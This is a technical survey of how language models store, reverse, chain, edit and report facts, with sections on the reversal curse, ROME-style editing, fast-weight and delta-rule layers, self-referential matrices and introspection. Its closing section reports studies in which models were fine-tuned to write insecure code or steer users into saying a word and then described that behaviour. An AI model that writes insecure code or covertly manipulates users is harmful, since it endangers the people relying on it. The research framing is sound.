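Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of these people the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A further group of facts appeared in both orders, which gave the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible. These are the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

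| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data, so it had not learned the reverse direction even weakly. Neither larger models nor a dataset of 40,000 documents improved the result. But when the fact was in the prompt rather than only in the weights, GPT-3 models of every size, from 350 million parameters up, reversed it at least 96% of the time.

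Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. Given the parent from one of the resulting pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is more tentative because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

"The Reversal Curse" suggests that models trained on "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A" because of how training updates the weights. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, which may add information about B to the model's representation of A. The update doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B, so B's representation need not change.

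An associative memory is the simplest example of this. If it stores the fact as v_B ⊗ k_A, A's key retrieves B, but B's key retrieves nothing unless the two keys overlap. The matrix contains the pair, since multiplying it from the left by v_B gives a multiple of A's key, but the network only multiplies from the right. In this toy case the failure is in retrieval, and storing a second entry, v_A ⊗ k_B, could repair it.

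### Reversal as a binding problem

A model could also avoid the problem by learning a general rule, such as that "x's wife is y" implies "y's husband is x". Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested whether standard transformers can do this. They trained the models on six pairs of inverse relations, with facts in both directions for one set of entities and in only one direction for another, then evaluated them on the missing direction.

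The transformers succeeded when every entity had its own single vector. Their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) was between 0.81 and 0.98. When each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0%.

Wang and Sun conclude that the transformer fails to bind two representations of the same entity. It assembles "Mary Stone" in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it predicts the name, and nothing in training ties the two together. They identify a further problem with names that share tokens. If α and β are the hidden activations that two names produce, a training step of size η changes the first entity's vector a by

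Δa = −η(α · α)g_a − η(α · β)g_b

where g_a and g_b are the gradients for the two entities. The second term is interference. The more the activations overlap, the more learning about one person changes the model's representation of the other.

To deal with the first problem, Wang and Sun trained the network to predict the vector of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name, so that it used the same kind of vector for reading an entity and predicting one. This network learned to reverse facts. It performed worse as it became deeper and as more entities shared each token, but adding a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate storage restored much of the lost performance. Adding the memory layer to a standard transformer did not help, which suggests that the mismatch between reading and predicting is the main obstacle. The remedy is far from general, because the researchers had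 to know in advance where the network represents each entity.

Reversal also matters for variables stored in weights. Suppose a model learns that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z. After computing 8, it must turn "8 equals Z" into "Z equals 8" before it can use Z in another sum. Wang and Sun's network did this over three steps, with thousands of facts stored in its weights. It beat o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts.

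### Training that restores the reverse direction

The most direct remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* by reversing the training text while keeping names intact. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. The study attributes the failure to word order rather than to difficulty with the meaning of inverse relations.

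Another approach is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions on facts about fictional celebrities. BERT-Large, which fills gaps using the words on both sides, reached 86% on reversed questions. Gemma 3 4B reached 45% after training on sentences with gaps, each followed by the complete sentence. Ordinary training left accuracy near zero. Both methods scored 0% when the researchers hid only the relation and the second entity, so that the models never had to restore the first.

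Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that training created separate entries for a fact and its reverse, even in the successful models. The hidden activations for the two were far apart. In Gemma, a linear classifier given the difference between the activations for two facts could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. A nonlinear link between the entries remains possible.

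Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a model to partly reverse facts without training it on any reversed fact. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on statements about 100 couples. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the statements were that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The model then answered reversed questions, such as who Bob's wife is, correctly about 50% of the time.

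A simplified case with two entities shows why statements that seem empty can help. Write the strengths of the links between them as a matrix, with inputs A and B as columns and outputs A and B as rows. The fact "A → B" requires a 1 in the lower left, and x is the untrained link from B back to A:

fact alone: [[0, x], [1, 0]]

fact with "A → A" and "B → B": [[1, x], [1, 1]]

In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, training favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The first matrix has norm 1 + |x|, so x stays at 0. The norm of the second falls from √5 (about 2.24) when x is 0 to 2 when x is 1. The matrix with the smallest norm that stores the fact together with the two identities therefore also stores the reverse link.

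Real models follow this theory only loosely. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token names and 10% with three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Replacing "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with "the name of Alice is Alice" eliminated the benefit, although the theory treats the two as equivalent.

Diffusion language models, which restore hidden words in any order, are less prone to the reversal curse, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses that found reversal failures even with attention in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse, so some apparent failures are correct behaviour. For example, Tereshkova was a cosmonaut, but a model asked to name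 a cosmonaut could correctly name someone else.

### One layer that answers in every direction

Weights can hold facts that work from any side. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct a feed-forward layer that receives any two members of a subject–relation–answer triple and returns the remaining one. For a fact such as "Jack was born in Boston", it has three hidden units:

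| Hidden unit detects | Hidden unit adds |
|---|---|
| Jack + born in | Boston |
| Jack + Boston | born in |
| born in + Boston | Jack |

All the words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the input is the sum of two of them, and each hidden unit squares its dot product with the input. For the input "Jack + born in", the matching unit computes (1 + 1)² = 4, while a unit that matches only one of the two words computes 1. Several partial matches can support the same wrong answer, but their total over the whole layer is never more than 2, so the correct answer, Boston, always scores highest.

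The reversal curse is therefore a limit of ordinary training rather than of what weights can store. The construction assumes that each relation pairs every subject with a different answer, since otherwise the reverse question would have no single answer. It also needs 3 million hidden units for 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, although more compact versions exist. It gets its symmetry by storing every fact three times, so correcting Jack's birthplace would mean changing all three entries. Coda-Forno and colleagues similarly found that trained models store the two directions separately.

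Once a layer can retrieve stored facts in every direction, a network can learn to use it from little data. Huang and colleagues froze the layer and fine-tuned the attention on prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?", where the network had to name the relation and then the answer. Eight training sequences were often enough for the network to learn this.

### Two steps without writing anything down

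To answer "Where was Ann's mother born?" in one pass through its layers, a model has to retrieve Eve, the intermediate entity that researchers call the bridge, and then use her to retrieve the birthplace. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts they had learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with one from their original training. The models did well on the invented facts when they could write out the intermediate step, so the facts were in the weights.

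Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced this kind of failure in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, and on two-step questions that used only 95% of those facts. The transformer learned to answer new two-step questions about the 95%, and later some that began with a fact from the other 5%. When the second step needed a fact from that 5%, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

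Zhang and colleagues trace this to where the lookups happen. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that were used as a second step in training. Other facts are stored too early in the network for the second step to use them. This problem doesn't arise in a database, because every query reaches the same copy of a record.

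If this is right, running the same layers twice should help, because the second pass can use any fact the first pass can. Zhang and colleagues trained a version in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four. Accuracy rose to 97% when the second step needed a fact from the 5% group, and to 84% when both steps did. On text made from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) argues that controlled studies of two-step questions have trained networks only on the answers, whereas language models learn to predict every token.

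Recent large models do better than the early failures suggested. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. He chose questions on which guessing the likeliest answer would succeed less than 5% of the time:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
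|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. The last two rows come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. There is a small chance its scores are too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning and had to discard the answers that showed any. Later in 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reported that this model was much better at such questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at a reasoning setting for which no hidden steps were reported.

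A strong model chains facts much better when they are in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on the questions above, but when Greenblatt supplied lookup tables for every step and repeated the problem, it answered two-step and three-step questions perfectly. This task is easier because the model can match strings exactly. Smaller models struggle even with the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts that state three people's birth years, and then that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. All the models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the transformers with 8 billion reached only about 50%. All the models retrieved a directly stated year at least 99% of the time. Chaining can therefore fail even when the facts are in the prompt, whereas reversal fails only for facts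 stored in the weights.

### Correcting one fact with a rank-one edit

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a stored fact by editing one matrix in one feed-forward layer. They treat the matrix W as an associative memory in which the key k* is the layer's hidden activation at the last token of the subject's name. A search then finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer.

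The edit has to make W return v* for k* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. It adds a product of two vectors, which is what "rank one" means:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) ⊗ u

If u · k* = 1, the new matrix returns exactly v* for k*. For any other key kᵢ, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by u · kᵢ. Minimising the sum of the squared overlaps (u · kᵢ)², while keeping u · k* = 1, gives

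u = C⁻¹k* / (k* · C⁻¹k*), where C = k₁ ⊗ k₁ + k₂ ⊗ k₂ + …

ROME estimates C from the keys that occur in ordinary text.

Suppose Ann's key is (1, 0) and Pete's is (1, 1), and that Rome is (2, 1), Oslo is (0, 3) and Paris is (5, 0). The matrix [[2, −2], [1, 2]] then stores that Ann lives in Rome and Pete in Oslo. To move Ann to Paris:

C = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], so C⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] and u = (1, −1)

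v* − Wk* = (5, 0) − (2, 1) = (3, −1)

W_new = [[2, −2], [1, 2]] + [[3, −3], [−1, 1]] = [[5, −5], [0, 3]]

The new matrix returns Paris for Ann and still returns Oslo for Pete. Here u is the unbinding vector for Ann's key. If the edit had used Ann's key instead of u, Pete's value would have become (3, 2), which matches neither city. A real layer has many more keys than dimensions, so no u can be orthogonal to all the other keys, and every edit disturbs some other facts slightly.

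In this calculation, the edit changes what the layer returns for Ann but adds nothing that would lead from Paris back to her. Berglund and colleagues note that Meng and colleagues' edits did not carry over to the reverse direction, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* describes the same weakness in later editing methods.

### Whether the consequences change too

If Ann moves to Paris, she now lives in France, but her birthplace stays the same. Ripple-effect tests check whether editing a stored fact updates the facts that depend on it and leaves other facts unchanged. Roi Cohen and colleagues introduced the usual benchmark, RippleEdits, in 2024. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) explains what each RippleEdits measure covers.

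*SUIT* (2025) compares three successors to ROME on 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects, which it describes as an especially severe test. MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, AlphaEdit restricts it to directions that other stored facts barely use, and SUIT restricts the edit's key and value to selected directions.

| What the test checks | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
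| Facts that follow by a logical rule | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Two-step questions that start with the edited fact | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Two-step questions that end with the edited fact | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The new fact under another name for the subject | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Other correct answers to the same question | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | 22% | 60% | 50% |

The zeros here are in the third row, although *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the hardest category. This may be because these methods store the new fact so that the subject's name retrieves it. The phrase "the city where Tim's wife lives" doesn't contain Ann's name, so the model may never produce the key that retrieves her new address. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer similarly failed on facts that had never served as a second step.

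Questions that start with the edited fact have a different weak point, because the model has to recognise the new answer in the next step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) translated the vector for this linking answer, called the bridge, into words at the layers where the second step uses it. With AlphaEdit, the vector decoded to the new entity in 68% of those layers, and the model answered 53% of two-step questions correctly. LEGIBLE, which trains the vector to decode to the new entity, raised these figures to 84% and 71%. Methods that left the vector decoding to the old entity in about half the layers scored only 18% to 36%.

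The same treatment helps with facts that a model already has. Qwen2.5-7B answered 75% of two-step questions correctly when it could answer both single questions. Rewriting the first fact with LEGIBLE, without changing its content, raised this to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. The weights already held both facts, so the improvement came from storing the first one in a form that later layers could use.

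## Networks that rewrite their own weights while running

Some networks change their own weights as they read each token, whereas with ROME, a researcher edits a trained model from outside. These networks have slow weights, which are learned during training and then stay fixed, and fast weights, which the slow weights keep changing while the network runs.

In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg proposed using rapidly changing connections, or fast weights, to bind variables. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut studied a network in which each weight was the sum of a slow part and a fast part. But according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 learned by gradient descent how to make quick changes to fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced networks that did, now called fast weight programmers.

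### One network programs another

In the simplest modern form, the slow network is a single layer that turns each input into a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast network is a matrix W that starts at zero. At each step, the network adds one product to W and then reads from it:

W_new = W + v ⊗ k

y = W_new q

W is an associative memory that the network fills while it runs. Training adjusts the slow weights until they compute useful keys and values, whereas a designer chose the roles and fillers in Smolensky's tensor products. If a text says that Ann loves pie, the slow weights might compute a key from "Ann" and a value from "pie". The fast weights would then contain this particular pair, while the slow weights would contain the procedure for storing pairs. Since the network computes the fast weights for one text and then discards them, they are also activations in the sense used so far.

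The product keeps the slow network small. The network would have to output a million numbers at each step to set every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix directly, but it needs to output only 2,000 for a key and a value.

### Why linear attention is the same computation

An attention head in a standard transformer keeps a list of all earlier keys and values. Without softmax, its output for a query q is

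y = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …

Each term v(k · q) equals (v ⊗ k)q, so q can move outside the sum:

y = (v₁ ⊗ k₁ + v₂ ⊗ k₂ + …)q = Wq

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the network can build it up one token at a time and discard the list, as a fast weight programmer does.

Suppose the key (1, 0) has the value 5 and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 2. Because the values are single numbers, W has only one row. For the query (0.6, 0.8), the two methods give the same result:

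attention: 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 5

fast weights: W = 5(1, 0) + 2(0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6), and 6.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 5

Both are wrong, because the value stored for this key is 2. The keys overlap, so 60% of the first value leaks into the answer. Softmax can suppress this leak. If a head multiplies its scores by 10 before applying softmax, the second key gets 98% of the attention and the output is 2.05. But softmax requires a separate score for each key, so the network can't combine the keys before it has the query. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, conclude that a growing list of keys and values is worth keeping only with softmax. Without softmax, a fixed-size matrix can do everything the list can.

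Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced linear transformers in 2020. These models replace softmax with a function φ, applied to each key and query separately, and divide the output by the sum of the scores. Otherwise, they compute the same thing as Schmidhuber's networks. The computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in standard attention, but they perform considerably worse than standard attention.

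### Correcting instead of adding

A long text has more keys than the weight matrix can keep separate. A network that only adds to the matrix also can't replace a stored value. If Ann moves from Rome to Oslo, looking up her key returns the sum of the vectors for the two cities.

Schlag and colleagues therefore switched to the delta rule, in a network now called DeltaNet:

W_new = W + β(v − Wk) ⊗ k

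The network first reads Wk, the value the matrix currently returns for the key k, then writes only the difference between the new value v and Wk. The slow weights also compute the write strength β, a number between 0 and 1. If k has length 1 and β is 1, the updated matrix returns exactly v for k.

In the example, the matrix after the first pair is (5, 0), which already returns 3 for the second key. The difference from the wanted value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the rule adds −1 × (0.6, 0.8):

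| | Matrix | Value read for (1, 0) | Value read for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first pair | (5, 0) | 5 | 3 |
| Second pair stored by plain addition | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2 | 5 |
| Second pair stored by the delta rule | (4.4, −0.8) | 4.4 | 2 |

The delta rule stores the new pair correctly but lowers the first value from 5 to 4.4. In general, a write to key k changes the value read for another key k′ by

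β(v − Wk)(k · k′)

which is −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 here. This interference vanishes when the keys are perpendicular, or when the matrix already returned the right value and there was nothing to correct.

Each further round through the two pairs would leave 36% of the error, but a text might state a fact only once. ROME would reach the exact matrix, (5, −1.25), in one step because it uses statistics about the other keys, whereas the delta rule uses only the current key.

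The delta rule is most useful when a key repeats. Suppose a text first gives the key (1, 0) the value 5 and later the value 2. Looking up that key then returns 7 under plain addition and 2 under the delta rule with full strength, as a computer would after reassigning a variable. A standard transformer keeps both values and has to attend to the later one, which might help explain why the models tested in *When Context Changes* so often answered with an outdated value. But the delta rule removes the old value only if the slow weights compute the same key both times, and it does not ensure that two mentions of Ann produce the same key.

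Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet has consistently outperformed plain addition in language modelling, games, time series classification and image generation.

### Delta-rule layers in current language models

The delta rule removes an old value only when a similar key comes up again. Gated DeltaNet, a later version, also lets the whole matrix fade. Kimi Delta Attention, which Du (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced, makes the fading more selective. Both use the update

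W_new = WD + β(v − WDk) ⊗ k

where D multiplies each coordinate of the keys by a factor between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet uses the same factor for every coordinate. With a factor of 0.9, the matrix (5, 0) becomes (4.5, 0), and every stored value shrinks by 10% whatever it represents. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each coordinate, so it can keep some directions while others fade. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, however, one number β still controls the whole edit.

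These layers are now common in large open-weight models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three quarters of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet and the rest use full attention. In July 2026 the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with three such layers for every layer of full attention. In preliminary experiments with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

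The hybrids include full-attention layers because a fast matrix can keep only a limited number of keys exactly separate. In Qwen3.5 the matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns, so the limit is 128 keys, while K3 accepts texts of a million tokens. Full attention keeps every key and value but uses much more memory. These hybrids also limit how far earlier findings about binding apply, because most of those findings come from models in which every layer could attend to each earlier token separately, and most layers in the hybrids can't.

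Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, give up the single β. Their layer decides separately how much of the old value to erase and how much of the new one to write, and it makes both decisions coordinate by coordinate. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether these could retrieve a value hidden in a long text. To isolate the effect of the delta rule, they also trained a version of the same size that kept the adjustable gates but added new values without first subtracting the old reading:

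| What the model has to retrieve | With the correction | With plain addition |
|---|---|---|
| A number, from about 4,000 tokens | 93.0% | 85.4% |
| A long random code, from about 2,000 tokens | 89.8% | 72.1% |
| The value for one of several keys, from about 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The correction hardly changed results on ordinary language modelling, so it matters mainly when stored pairs compete. The last row shows how much interference remains even with the correction. On the same test, Gated DeltaNet scored 27.8% and Kimi Delta Attention 28.0%.

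The choice of update rule still matters when a model includes some full-attention layers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained such models, with 31.6 billion parameters. The model with the new layer averaged 62.7% on tests of knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense, compared with 61.3% for Kimi Delta Attention and 60.1% for Mamba-2, which fades old values but doesn't correct them.

### A matrix that changes its own update rule

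In all these models, the slow weights stay fixed, so the way the network computes its keys, values and write strengths never changes. A further network could reprogram the slow weights, but then its own weights would be fixed. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, avoid this regress by using one matrix for everything. Leaving out the functions that keep the numbers in a suitable range, it computes

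y, k, q, β = Wx

W_new = W + β(Wq − Wk) ⊗ k

The same matrix W produces the output y, the key, the query and the write strength. Multiplying W by the query gives the new value, Wq. Gradient descent trains only the initial values of W.

A toy version with two inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows how an edit can change later edits. The matrix has one entry for each input, which contains an answer, a key and a query. The key says which entry to overwrite, and the query says which entry to copy:

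| Entry | Answer | Overwrites | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | B | A |
| B, at the start | 2 | A | B |
| B, after the network has processed A | 5 | B | A |

When the network processes A at full strength, it replaces all of entry B with a copy of entry A. B's answer changes from 2 to 5, and its instruction changes too, so processing B would no longer overwrite entry A as it would have at the start.

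In the toy, each new value is read from the matrix itself, so an edit can only recombine what the matrix already holds. The slow weights of a DeltaNet can instead compute a new value directly from the input.

Schmidhuber's self-referential networks of the 1990s gave every weight its own numerical address, so the network could read and change one weight at a time, much as a program changes a memory cell. The modern version uses keys and values to update its weight matrix, which changes many weights at once.

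### What self-modification added

Irie and colleagues first tested whether the matrix could learn new categories of images from a few labelled examples. It chose among five categories, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With one example per category, it was 97.4% accurate on handwritten characters and 47.0% on photographs, about the same as DeltaNet (97.2% and 47.0%). With five examples per category, it was slightly less accurate than DeltaNet on photographs (61.4% against 62.7%).

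The self-referential matrix did better than DeltaNet when the task changed partway through. Each network classified a stream of handwritten characters, receiving the right label after each guess, and then the stream switched to photographs without warning. The two were almost equally accurate on the characters, but on the photographs the self-referential matrix averaged 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%.

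In the third experiment, each network learned six video games together and then played levels it had never seen:

| Network | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| No memory | 16.4 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 15.7 |
| Self-referential matrix with its changes disabled | 15.3 |
| Self-referential matrix with its changes erased every 50 steps | 16.1 |
| DeltaNet | 18.6 |
| Self-referential matrix | 20.0 |

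The two rows with disabled or erased changes are good evidence that the network made useful edits and relied on keeping them. There is much less evidence that it benefited from changing its own update rule. Its lead over DeltaNet, whose update rule is fixed, is 1.4 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (1.8 and 1.7). The write strengths also stayed between 0.50 and 0.65 throughout the games, although they could have ranged from 0 to 1. The 2.9-point lead after the switch to photographs is better evidence, because changing how it adapts helps a network on that task.

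Irie and colleagues note that networks without memory can solve the main tasks in their experiments, so they tested sequence processing very little. They also warn that nothing guarantees a network will keep optimizing its original training objective after it has modified itself for a long time.

### Memories that train while the model runs

A write with the delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the matrix returns and the value it should return. One can therefore think of the slow weights as training the fast matrix on one example at a time. Titans, a design by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, replaces the matrix with a small neural network, which the model trains on each new key and value while it processes a text.

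Writing to one key of a matrix memory leaves the values for perpendicular keys unchanged. A nonlinear memory, such as a network with a hidden layer, can store more complicated associations but loses this guarantee. Perpendicular keys can activate some of the same hidden units, so writing to one may change the value stored for the other.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) combines Titans with self-reference in an architecture called Hope. Separate small memories compute the keys, values, learning rates and rates of forgetting, and each also generates the target values for its own training. Only the query calculation stays fixed. To save time, the model processes text in chunks, and a change to these memories affects the keys and values only from the next chunk on.

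They trained several models from scratch and tested retrieval from texts of about 16,000 tokens:

| What the model has to retrieve | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8% | 100% | 100% |
| A number | 94.2% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| A long random code | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% |
| The value for one of several keys | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% |

Hope matched or beat Titans on every test. But the transformer did far better at telling several keys apart, the ability that matters most for binding, so self-modification doesn't remove the limits of a fixed-size memory.

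Hope also has a chain of feed-forward blocks that keep learning at different rates, some updating after a few tokens and others only after thousands. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned. Slower blocks keep information longer, so they may still hold what a fast block has lost.

To test this, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then translate from both. A model that could only use the text in its context did much worse than when it learned each language separately. A version with three extra levels of memory almost matched those separate results. This is evidence that the blocks retain useful information, but it does not show whether they can change one word's translation without affecting others.

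Self-referential updates can also be unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-referential part of Hope to image recognition, limits the size of each update because unrestricted updates were too unstable for vision models.

### Models that write their own training data

The SEAL method, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), makes weight changes that persist after the current text. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples based on the passage and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples then changes the weights. An outer loop of reinforcement learning tries different self-edits, tests the model after each one, and rewards those that improved its performance.

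In one experiment with SEAL, the updated model answered questions about a passage that was no longer in its prompt. Fine-tuning on data the model had generated itself raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0% and worked better than fine-tuning on data from GPT-4.1. The reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to produce restatements that are useful for its own training.

A self-edit can state a fact explicitly, such as "Ann lives in Paris". It could also state the fact in both directions, which helped models avoid the reversal curse in other experiments. But the model chooses only the training text and settings, and gradient descent determines which weights change and by how much. A follow-up to SEAL, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system. Like SEAL, though, it limits self-edits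 to training data and settings and uses a fixed method of updating the weights.

### Which edits have a target

The systems differ in what they read before an edit, what they write, what decides the edit and how long it lasts:

| System | Reads | Writes | What decides the edit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | The current token | A new key–value pair | Fixed slow weights | Until the text ends |
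| Delta-rule layer | The token and the value now stored for its key | The difference from the new value | Fixed slow weights | Until it fades, another write alters it or the text ends |
| Self-referential matrix | The input and two readings of itself | New answers, keys, queries and write strengths | The matrix itself | Until a later edit or the end of the task |
| Titans | The token and the memory's error | Changes throughout a small network | Fixed slow weights | Until it fades, another write alters it or the text ends |
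| Hope's feed-forward blocks | A stretch of text | Changes throughout a block | A training objective and a fixed schedule | Longer in blocks that update less often |
| SEAL | A passage or task | Training examples, which then change the model's weights | The model chooses the examples, and gradient descent the weights | Until later training changes it |

Only the delta rule comes close to editing a chosen relation. It finds the value stored for one key and replaces it with any other value, including one that never occurred in training, whereas linear attention can add a pair but can't replace one. Whether other pairs stay the same depends on how far their keys overlap with the edited key. The self-referential matrix makes the same kind of targeted write, but a single write can change both an answer and the rules for later edits.

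The others adjust weights in bulk, even when the adjustment has a specific purpose. Titans trains its memory on one pair at a time, but each step can change weights that other pairs use. Hope's slower blocks and SEAL spread the content of a whole passage over many weights. The fading in Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention is also a bulk change because it weakens everything stored in a given direction.

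Even for the delta rule, replacing the value for a key edits a relation only if the key stands for something like "where Ann lives". The slow weights could instead compute keys that mix the person with the wording of the sentence or its position in the text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues measured whether their models retrieved the right value, but did not examine what the keys represent. An interchange intervention could test this. After the model reads that Ann lives in Rome and Pete in Oslo, a researcher would replace the value for one key in the fast matrices, then check whether the model gives a new city for Ann and still answers Oslo for Pete.

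## Whether language models can report what they have stored

To answer that Ann loves pie, a language model has to use a record of that pair, but it doesn't need information about the record itself, such as whether it exists or where it came from. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this to the difference between ordinary programs, which only use values in memory, and reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

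Suppose a researcher swaps the binding IDs in "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", so that the model answers that Ann loves jam. The model uses the altered record to answer but doesn't report on it. To report that its record pairs Ann with jam while the text pairs her with pie, the model would have to represent the record as separate from the text.

A language model can draw on its activations when reporting what it has stored, because attention gives each token access to the activations at earlier tokens, but it can't read its weights this way. A weight matrix multiplies the vector it receives and passes on the result, and no step in a standard transformer copies the matrix's own entries into the residual stream. A self-referential matrix, by contrast, looks up its own entries in order to edit them.

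A model can still report what it has stored by indirect means. It can retrieve a fact and infer that the fact was stored. It can work out what it would do in an imagined situation, because it processes a description of that situation with the same weights it would use in a real one. It can also read its earlier answers, or repeat general claims about language models from its training text.

A language model may report correctly on its stored knowledge without inspecting that knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a model in which the mechanism for telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts associated with those names.

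### Describing a tendency learned in fine-tuning

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model that had learned to choose risky lotteries described itself as risk-seeking. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play a game of getting the user to say a particular word without saying it first.

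Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments with open-weight models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked, for example, "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour:

| What the model learned | Fine-tuning of all layers | Rank-one change to one matrix | One added activation vector |
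|---|---|---|---|
| To take risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| To write insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| To make the user say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| To make the user say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

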